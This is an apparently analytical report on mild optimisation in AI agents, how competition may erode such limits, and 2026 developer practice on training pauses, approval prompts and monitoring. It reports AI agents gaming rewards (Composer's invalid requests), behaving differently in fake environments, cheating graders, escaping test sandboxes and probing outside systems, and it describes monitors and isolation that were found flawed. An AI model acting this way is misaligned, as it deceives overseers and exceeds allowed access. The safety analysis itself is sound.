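Designers can let an agent explore freely in a simulator, where crashes do no harm, and then keep it close to the resulting policy in the real world. Wendl and colleagues tested part of this plan on a remote-controlled race car that makes 60 decisions a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. They trained a cautious policy in a simulator, then let it continue learning on the real track. Over five repeats, the average harm stayed within the limit, and the car eventually earned about twice as much reward as the simulator-trained policy. A second version, which started from about ten minutes of recorded driving instead, also improved while staying within the limit.

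In the simulator-only tests, researchers trained the cautious policies under many versions of the physics and penalised them for entering situations where the versions disagreed. The agents stayed within their budgets even when random disturbances shifted the controls by up to an eighth of their range. This training prepares an agent for the kinds of error its designers anticipated, but other kinds can still make it fail.

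An agent that explores a simulator more freely is also more likely to exploit the simulator's errors and learn behaviour that works only there. Carey cites simulated creatures that learned to swim or walk by gaining energy from errors in how the program calculated collisions.

Logged data record real events, so they avoid this problem, but they cover only what earlier policies did. They can help a company evaluate a quantilizer before deploying it. Suppose the company has a million records of its base policy's decisions in similar situations. A 0.1-quantilizer uses only the top 10% of that policy's choices, so the company can average the results of about 100,000 records to estimate how well the quantilizer would do. For q = 0.001, only about 1,000 records are relevant, and for an action that the base policy never takes there are none. The records are therefore least helpful for rare successes,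 where mildness slows learning most. They are also weak evidence about rare harms, which may not appear in the log at all.

A company can widen the coverage by choosing at random for a while. ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion retailer, did this for seven days with 80 items and 1,374,327 visitors, so each item appeared more than 17,000 times. *A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation* (2026) later used the results to simulate learning algorithms over up to a million rounds. Researchers can reuse such a record without risk to anyone, but ZOZOTOWN first had to explore on real customers, which it could do because a poor fashion recommendation does little damage.

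Without such experiments, a system's predictions about content it has rarely shown can be too high or too low. Pinterest's models tended to underestimate engagement with new posts. Taobao's model overestimated clicks by about 15% in categories that a user hadn't seen recently, compared with 4% in familiar ones. Gudmundsson and colleagues say that giving more weight to the few records of new content isn't enough if the system has hardly ever shown any. They made the models depend less on a post's past popularity, which reduced the need for exploration, but still added a bonus for posts with few showings.

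No amount of old data can answer some questions. Records of Zonlex's familiar page don't show what an untried page would earn. People may also change their behaviour in response to a new policy. In the Google experiment, Su and colleagues found that the advantage of exploration kept growing because creators in the exploring group were producing more videos that went on to succeed. Records from the old system couldn't have contained that response, and a simulator would have included it only if its designers had predicted it.

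### The missing comparison

To measure how much mildness slows learning, researchers would have to train the same learner at several levels of mildness and record, at each level, how many samples it takes to reach a fixed score and how much harm it does along the way. For quantilizers, they could use q = 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 and have each agent gather its own data. Even the mildest agent would have to be able to reach the score if fully informed, because otherwise a performance gap would look like slow learning. The harm would have to be something experimenters can count but the agent's reward leaves out, such as the trapped ball in Carey's pinball task.

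No published experiment seems to have measured both how much more experience a quantilizer needs and how much harm it avoids. The closest is a test in which Wendl and colleagues varied how pessimistically their agent estimated future harm. The agent had to swing a pole upright on a moving cart without leaving a permitted area. More pessimistic agents stayed within the area more reliably and earned only slightly less reward. The test covers a single task, lets the agent observe the harm, and reports learning curves but not the number of samples needed to reach a fixed score. The experiment on puzzle games measured how much more experience a language model needed under a strong KL penalty, but it recorded no harm.

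Such a comparison would also show how closely real agents follow the trade-off described earlier, in which halving q halves the shortest possible wait for a rare behaviour and doubles the upper bound on harm. Designers would have some reason to loosen the cap in similar tasks if measured harm hardly rose as q fell, but little reason to do so if learning hardly sped up.

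## Would competition push developers to relax mildness?

A developer choosing how mild to make an agent may care less about how many extra samples the agent needs than about whether the delay lets a rival get ahead. If a small lead is enough to win the customers, developers may relax even a limit that slows learning only slightly.

One reason to expect erosion is that developers can easily relax a limit unseen. They can lower q or β or raise α, each a single number that outsiders usually can't work out from the finished agent's behaviour. Relaxing the limit also speeds up learning, which soon brings gains the firm can measure, such as higher test scores or more sales. The harm the limit guards against is rare and hard to trace to a setting, and much of it may fall on people who are neither customers nor shareholders.

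### Two firms and one prize

Suppose two firms compete for a market worth 100, and each has a 50% chance of winning it. If one firm relaxes its limit and the other doesn't, the first firm's chance rises to 60%, an expected gain of 10. Relaxing also causes expected harm of 20, and the firm bears a fraction f of that through lawsuits, lost customers or damage to its own business. The firm therefore gains by relaxing if f is below 0.5, because its share of the harm, 20f, is then less than 10.

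Suppose f is 0.3, so that relaxing costs a firm 6. The table shows what the firm can expect to earn.

| | Rival stays mild | Rival relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stays mild | 50 | 40 |
| Firm relaxes | 54 | 44 |

Each firm earns 4 more by relaxing, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore relax, their chances return to 50%, and each ends up with 44 instead of 50. Other people bear a further 28 in harm. If f were 0.6, relaxing would cost each firm 12 and leave it 2 worse off whether or not its rival relaxed, so both would stay mild.

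Restraint is more fragile if one relaxed firm is enough to cause a disaster that hurts both. Suppose each firm loses 12 as soon as either relaxes, and nothing more if the second follows. Neither firm wants to relax first, because it would get 48 instead of 50. But once its rival has relaxed, a firm gets 28 if it stays mild and 38 if it follows. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result for a race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI). If a catastrophe harms all players equally, the size of that harm doesn't affect when they deploy, and they may race even when they expect to lose by it. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that firms keep racing for a prize with negative expected value once the market exceeds a critical size.

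### Models of trading safety for speed

Many later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity.

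Suppose no team knows any capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more than losing to a rival. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(en)

or at full safety, s = 1, if μ/(en) is more than 1. With e = 1 and μ = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose full safety.

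The formula also shows why it matters how much mildness slows learning, although Armstrong and colleagues don't apply it to mildness. Full safety takes 1 off a team's score, so μ measures how much capabilities vary compared with the speed lost to safety. Halving this loss would have the same effect as doubling μ. The two teams with e = 1 would then choose full safety, and the chance of disaster would fall from 50% to zero.

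More information makes the race riskier in this model. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any capability, 33% if each team knows only its own and 42% if everyone knows both. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, traces part of this result to the assumption that the slightest lead decides the race. It finds that when luck matters more, public information is often safer than private information, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less. It also finds that the danger grows if the losers' systems can cause harm too, since each team then relies on the others' precautions. Assuming that losers can cause harm seems to suit mildness better, because an agent can do hidden harm without being the market leader.

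Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people behave in such races by having 338 participants play in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely. Unsafe moves gave a larger immediate reward but increased the player's risk of a setback on winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, players chose unsafe moves about as often with a maximum of 90% as with 60%. In an unplanned analysis, players were more likely to move unsafely after their opponent had, and tended to do so more when they were behind.

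If firms behave as the participants did, one firm's decision to relax mildness could spread to others, and making firms bear more of the harm might help less than the two-firm example suggests. But the participants weren't running companies, and their risky moves endangered only their own winnings.

### Why firms might stay mild

Customers and courts can raise the chance that an unsafe firm is found out. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), firms share a market in proportion to their speed, but an unsafe firm that is found out earns nothing from that round. Suppose an unsafe firm is 50% faster than its safe rival, so it gets 60% of the market instead of 50%. If we ignore the cost of the precautions and any final prize, a one-in-six chance of being found out cancels the gain.

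An unsafe choice is harder to discover when it is a hidden number. An inspector who can sample both the base policy and the agent could check a cap of 1/q by comparing how often each takes a given action. That takes a few hundred samples for an action with a base rate of 1%, but millions for one with a base rate of one in a million. Insurers might get better access than customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that if frontier AI firms had to carry insurance against catastrophe, insurers would probably raise minimum safety standards, since insurers don't face the same trade-offs between research projects as competing firms.

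Firms may also hold back out of fear for their own survival. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. Suppose progress at full speed raises a firm's own profit by 2% a month and lowers its rival's by 1%, safety research moves at half that speed, and the risk is the same however far ahead the leader is. If the risk is below 0.5% a month, two firms that start level with safety research can't sustain restraint. Above 1%, restraint is stable and unrestricted racing isn't. Between 0.5% and 1%, either is stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

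Hidden settings weaken restraint in that middle range, where a firm holds back because its rival would respond to any cheating by racing. Fudenberg and Koh show that if progress becomes visible after a delay, this threat works only when the delay is short enough. A rival may eventually notice faster progress without ever learning that a looser β caused it. Above the upper cut-off, restraint can survive any delay, but the risk counts only if it threatens the firms themselves, because harm to outsiders gives them no such reason to slow down.

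The incentive to relax mildness also depends on how much better winning is than losing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can race or accept a moratorium. A country that wins by racing avoids catastrophe 85% of the time. If a safe loss is worth half as much as a safe win and a catastrophe is worth nothing, a country with an even chance of winning gains by racing alone only if that raises its chance above 71%. If a safe loss is worth 80% of a safe win, the country never gains by racing alone. Firms could narrow the gap between winning and losing by sharing the prize. In the two-firm example with f = 0.3, neither firm would relax mildness if the loser received more than 20 of the 100, because the extra chance of winning would then be worth less than 6.

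A rule that binds every firm removes most of the gain from relaxing mildness, if someone can enforce it. University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, which describes the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, says this may be one reason firms ask for regulation. It also reports that one firm's credible commitment to move more cautiously should lead rivals to slow down. In the model in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, rivals respond to a little restraint by slowing down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each firm would have without the prize, where N is the number of firms. With two firms any prize is enough, but with five the prize must be worth more than 15 times what each would have without it.

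Firms can follow a common rule and still offset some of its benefit. In Gan's illustrative scenario, three racing firms must put 25% of their computing power into safety instead of 5%, and they respond by raising the share for capability research from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, compared with about 4% if they also coordinate their speed. These figures aren't forecasts, but firms might also offset a required q by expanding some other risky activity. Firms could try to agree on limits privately, but Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the threat of antitrust scrutiny may deter even beneficial cooperation.

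### A short delay and a lasting slowdown

A firm's gain from relaxing mildness depends on how large a lead it gets. In Gan's model, each month of lead multiplies a firm's odds against a rival by about 1.08. That figure is an assumption he chose so that his racing firms would devote half their computing power to research. The table applies the figure to the two-firm example, again with a prize of 100 and harm of 20.

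| Delay that mildness causes | Lead from relaxing alone | Chance of winning | Gain | Firm relaxes if f is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month, once | 1 month | 51.9% | 1.9 | 0.09 |
| One month for each of three successive models | 3 months | 55.6% | 5.6 | 0.28 |
| 25% longer, on an 18-month project | 4.5 months | 58.4% | 8.4 | 0.42 |
| 25% longer, on a five-year project | 15 months | 75.5% | 25.5 | Any value |

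At f = 0.3, both firms stay mild in the first two rows and relax in the last two. In the last row, a firm would relax even if it had to pay for all the harm. Doubling the value of each month of lead would raise the first threshold to 0.19 and the third to 0.81, but a short delay would still create much less pressure to relax than a lasting slowdown.

Firms should therefore find it easier to keep conservative constraints, which cause a one-time delay, than a cap that slows every discovery. But a firm may face that delay again with each new model or task, and the delays can then add up, as the second row shows.

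Sharing experience across copies shortens the delay. A 0.01-quantilizer must wait at least 10,000 episodes on average for a one-in-a-million behaviour. At 100 episodes a day, that would take one agent 100 days, while 1,000 copies that pool their results could do it in under three hours. The quantilizer still needs more episodes than an unrestricted learner, but the lead a rival could gain shrinks from months to hours. Smaller firms with fewer copies would feel more pressure to relax mildness. Cheaper computing could help them, although *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that its effect on safety depends on whether safety or performance improves faster with more computing power.

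If rivals shared experience too, a firm could gain almost no lead by relaxing mildness. Gan shows that if firms published every capability finding immediately, they would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Delaying publication or keeping research private would restore some of the incentive to race.

A quantilizer can also keep performing worse than an agent with a looser cap long after both have finished learning, so a rival using the looser cap could continue to offer a better service. Competition should put the least pressure on limits that cause only a small, one-time loss during learning and no lasting performance gap.

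### Training, deployment and learning in use

Developers can relax mildness in training, in a deployed agent that no longer learns, or in one that continues to learn from its users. The pressure to relax it is probably strongest in training, where doing so speeds up learning directly and outsiders can't see it. Relaxing it there may do little immediate harm, but it could produce a policy far from the original base policy, with hidden harms that appear only after release. A firm could explore freely in training and then limit the finished agent, but if it uses the newly trained policy as the base, it loosens the limit just as the resets described earlier do.

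A deployed agent with a fixed policy no longer learns, so its limit can't slow learning. The pressure to relax the limit comes from the performance gap. Customers may object if the agent's mistakes harm them, which raises f. But they may want a looser limit when the harm falls on somebody else, for instance if an agent gets them better prices by misleading sellers.

Competition can encourage or discourage looser limits on an agent that learns while deployed. Looser limits may produce better data, which improves the service and attracts more users, who supply more data. But exploration also gives some users a worse service today. *Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) studies two firms that face the same bandit problem and learn only from the users who choose them. If every user picks the firm with the higher expected reward, each firm does best with a greedy algorithm,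 which never explores on purpose. A firm that explores loses users, so it has less data to improve with and can lose most of the market.

A firm that explores better can win if some users choose a firm at random, because it still gets data while its reputation is poor. In simulations, the first firm to enter the market also had reason to explore well, while a late entrant often did better with the greedy algorithm.

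Greedy algorithms explore little, but they aren't mild, because they take the action with the highest estimated reward even if the base policy would rarely take it. Strong competition for users could therefore favour cautious exploration and still put a quantilizer at a disadvantage because of its performance gap. A conservative constraint might even help a firm keep its users, though it wouldn't guard against hidden harm.

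A firm may also let its rivals take the risks. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms that can release a product now or test it first. The first to release gets a larger market share, and each firm bears only part of any harm. As the probability that the technology is unsafe rises, the firms go from releasing too early to releasing too little, because each would rather learn from the other's release. At still higher risk, both wait, as they would if they coordinated. For the same reason, a firm might keep its agent mild while a rival's similar but bolder agent discovers which actions cause trouble. This requires the firm to see what happens to its rival. Choi and colleagues also assume that firms can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm.

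### Evidence for and against erosion

A firm may loosen a limit for reasons other than competition, such as finding that the limit prevented no harm or that an accurate automatic checker made it unnecessary. The case that competition erodes limits would be stronger if firms loosened them soon after a rival released a better agent, if firms that had fallen behind loosened theirs first, or if limits that protect outsiders disappeared before limits that protect customers. It would be stronger still if a firm's own tests had shown that the limit it loosened prevented harm.

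Evidence against erosion would include firms keeping a limit even though they could have relaxed it unnoticed and had their agents learn much faster, customers paying more for mild agents, or insurers charging less to cover them. If firms without close rivals loosened their limits just as often as other firms, competition would probably not be the main cause. A limit that puts a firm at almost no disadvantage is weak evidence for either side, and one that firms keep only because the law requires it doesn't show that they would keep it voluntarily.

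Researchers would learn most by comparing the same firm before and after a close rival appeared, using a limit whose effects on learning speed and performance were already known. They would need dated records of q, β or α for both training and deployment, along with the firm's reasons for each change.

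## What developers have done under pressure

No developer seems to have announced deploying a quantilizer. Some firms have said they dropped the KL penalty when training reasoning models, but companies rarely publish settings like q, β or α for the agents they sell. They do publish other decisions about what agents may try, such as which actions need a person's approval and when to stop a training run. These are indirect evidence about mildness, because they show how firms trade speed against caution when rivals are close behind.

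Up to December 2026, firms gave agents more freedom in everyday use and weakened some written promises, but the two leading firms repeatedly slowed their own training to restrict what agents could do during it.

### Learning from live users

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains two of its models on data from their users. One of these models, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes a cycle in which Cursor releases a version of Tab, records which suggestions people accept, adjusts the model to make similar suggestions more likely, and releases it again. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Speed matters because the training method needs data from the current version. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so data are plentiful.

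In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns p − 0.25 on average, so the model learns to show only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of being accepted. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase and people worked as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected.

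Tab explores by drawing its suggestions at random from the probabilities it has learned, so two people in the same situation may see different ones. A bad suggestion briefly distracts a programmer but does little other harm.

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, can do more damage because it edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026) that Cursor could release a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor turns billions of tokens from users' sessions into rewards, runs the updated model on its own test suites, and releases it only if the scores haven't dropped significantly. In live comparisons, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. These gains are small, and Jackson and colleagues don't report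 how often any version did damage.

Cursor trains on live users partly because simulators can't imitate them well. Federico Cassano of Cursor adds, in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, that a model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one and then behaves differently in each.

Cursor's tests can catch a sudden drop in quality, but small changes can compound across updates, as they do when designers keep resetting a quantilizer's base policy. Even if each update could make an action at most 1% more likely, updates every five hours could make it about four times as likely in a month and 37 million times as likely in a year. Cursor's accounts of its updates don't mention a limit on the total change.

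Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. Cursor had discarded training examples in which the agent made an invalid request to read a file or run a command, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward never penalised code it hadn't written. Cursor saw the rate of edits falling and changed the reward.

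Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is easier to catch with real users than in a simulator, because users want the work done and respond badly when it isn't. That helps with failures that users notice, but it wouldn't reveal an agent that pleased its user by harming somebody else.

*RL in Real Life*, an article by the venture capital firm Greylock, names Cursor and Cognition as early adopters of this kind of training and describes continuous learning from users as the strongest self-reinforcing advantage a product can have. Greylock has a commercial interest in that claim, but the claim fits the feedback loop between data and users described earlier. The practice was still unusual in September 2025, when Jain wrote that most other providers released new models only every few months.

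### What users allow and what developers set

A limit can also loosen because customers turn it off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that its coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval before running a command or changing a file. Users could switch the prompts off, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) studied how many did.

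New users let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%, according to Blockchain News. Anthropic's update on the study reports that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause. According to the study, part of the shift may just be people changing a default setting that never suited them.

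Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* says they did so when something seemed unusual. They had switched from approving every step to watching for trouble, which protects them only if they can stop or undo harm in time.

On 14 August, Anthropic changed Claude Code's default so that new sessions on individual and team plans no longer ask for approval unless the user has chosen another setting (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). A classifier now checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default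 to most Claude apps the following week.

Anthropic's stated reason was that people had stopped reading the prompts. Users approved 97% of them, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with every check switched off. In a test with 1,053 paid participants, Anthropic had a research company replace one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Participants rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Participants who had already answered at least 50 prompts rejected the dangerous command only about 5% of the time.

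That last result is a problem for the theorems about mentors, which don't cover a mentor whose answers get worse the more often the agent asks. Asking less often, and about larger decisions, might help, since Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed.

Whether the new default loosened the limit depends on the user. It removed a safeguard for users who read every command carefully, although they could switch it back on, and added one for users who approved everything. Participants let through about 86% of the dangerous commands and the classifier let through 11%, so an agent would have to attempt roughly eight times as many dangerous commands under the classifier to do the same harm. But participants weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual.

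Anthropic's data from real use are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison leaves out how often each kind of session gets flagged.

Auto mode also had a commercial benefit. Users who adopted it on team and enterprise plans completed about 25% more code changes, though they may have been more productive to begin with. Anthropic also advertised auto mode's safety, publishing a commissioned test in which no attack hidden in outside content succeeded against its models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model in a similar mode. Higher productivity and protection from attacks both benefit the customer, so the example supports the idea that firms will compete on limits that protect customers,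 but it is weaker evidence about limits that protect other people.

### Pauses in training

Although competition should press hardest on limits in training, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their training in 2026 to make it safer.

| Firm | What stopped | How long | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to its training environments | About a month from April | Restarted with a new review process |
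| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks after a July incident | Restarted with tighter isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Restarted under new security requirements |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks after July incidents | Mostly restarted by 31 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Restarted without internet access |
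| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks from November | Due to last until at least January |

The April freeze came before any public incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company was producing training environments, the tasks and graders that a model learns from, faster than it could check them. In February it had thrown away three days of training after a model showed signs of cheating its graders. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs. Checks had fallen behind development, as one might expect under competition, but the company noticed and stopped to catch up.

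The later pauses followed incidents in which agents from both firms gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies named their training environments as part of the cause. To study this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment used only flawed environments, so a few flawed ones in a large mixture might do less damage. But it gave Anthropic evidence that screening environments prevents harm, and the company made its screening stricter.

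OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its first pause was meant to give it time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that the largest runs were still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said on 1 September that the main one had restarted, while some smaller experiments were still waiting.

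Anthropic disclosed its own pause only on 31 August, when some high-risk environments were still waiting for a manual review or a better classifier. Just over two weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had said that its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. The two statements are compatible, since it never stopped all training. But the pause couldn't encourage rivals to hold back during the weeks before they learned of it.

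In late September, OpenAI paused training again after an agent in training reached the internet through a configuration error. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company would not resume training until it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to need further pauses. Training resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

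OpenAI then restricted exploration much more tightly. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes training the company's frontier models offline. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* explains that agents browse stored copies of web pages, so they can try things without touching a live website. Like a simulator where a robot can crash safely, stored pages are an imperfect substitute, because they don't respond as a live site would.

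The block on internet access also has to work. OpenAI had other agents test it, and they found flaws in almost every service that still had a connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI says it repaired them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found other weaknesses when they reviewed the company's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told the groups it had since fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. OpenAI gave no date for reconnecting its agents.

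Unlike a pause, which delays work once, OpenAI's new monitoring uses computing power continuously. Detectors check every token a model produces and pass suspicious activity to more thorough automated reviewers. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to stop the run. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, so if computing power is scarce, every monitored run could take up to 20% longer. Competition should put more pressure on the monitoring than on a two-week pause, so whether OpenAI keeps it will be more informative than the pauses were.

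The pauses count against the view that competition quickly erodes every limit. But apart from Anthropic's April freeze, all of them followed incidents that outsiders could trace to a particular firm. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and Condon describes pressure on AI companies from lawmakers and technology experts. In the two-firm example, such pressure raises f, the share of the harm that the firm bears. A rare harm that nobody can trace to a looser setting would give a firm much less reason to stop.

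*Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a critical commentary from September, points out that both companies' pauses were also partial. It guesses that Anthropic's halt to risky training environments was much more expensive than its halt to security tests.

### Weaker promises and a longer delay

Anthropic weakened its written commitments in 2026, the same year it made its training stricter. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it intends to have as its models become more capable, and earlier versions included a pledge to pause if those safeguards fell behind. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the February 2026 version dropped this pledge for cases where Anthropic lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

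GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that in its place the company publishes a list of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic employees who supported the change said that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. They also noted that the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones, although many people had read it as a binding promise.

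Such a clause is a problem because it releases a firm from its promise in a close race, when the firm has most to gain from relaxing its limits. A firm with a long lead can pause without falling behind.

Anthropic nevertheless slowed down later in 2026 without a long lead. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported on 30 November that the company had postponed pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text and involves no exploration, so the delay is evidence only about the firm's willingness to give up speed. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes a passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that no incident prompted the delay and that six weeks is very substantial when the leading American firms are rarely more than a few months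 apart. If each month of lead multiplies a firm's odds of winning by 1.08, as Gan assumed, losing six weeks would lower its chance of beating an equal rival from 50% to about 47%.

According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), smaller experiments continued during the delay, which recovers some of the lost time. The delay began in the month Anthropic first sold shares to the public, when one might have expected investors to discourage it.

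In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to build its successors. He recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days. UNN, in *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), interprets the difference as a result of pressure from investors and rivals, though Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait. We would expect such a difference from the two-firm example, since a firm loses less by being cautious if its rivals have to be cautious too.

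In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when doing so puts it at a disadvantage, and sometimes doesn't. He also objects that by racing at all, the company encourages others to race, and that the safety standards it sets for them to copy are still badly inadequate.

OpenAI slowed one model because its written framework required it to. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would hold back development of Astra until it had suitable safeguards. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over its hacking ability. By 1 September, OpenAI considered the safeguards sufficient for release.

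Astra came with a monitor that can stop a task that looks unauthorised. OpenAI warned that the monitor would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, and it plans to reduce these interruptions over time. It could do so by making the monitor more accurate or by letting more risky actions through, and outsiders would need the monitor's error rates to tell which.

### Rules from outside

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that commercial incentives can start a race to the bottom, and called for slower progress in capabilities. His November proposals would let regulators block a release, a training run or internal use that carried an unacceptable risk, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He argues that companies can't achieve this voluntarily, because a single firm that ignored the rules could endanger everyone.

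The American government has preferred voluntary measures. In late September, President Trump agreed with China's president to share information about AI dangers, but told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes". On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The Associated Press described it as self-policing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

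An auditor could check whether a firm had loosened a limit that outsiders can't see. But the accord's reported terms don't restrict what an agent may try while it learns. Amodei's proposals apply only to frontier developers, so they might not cover a smaller company that updates an agent from live use several times a day.
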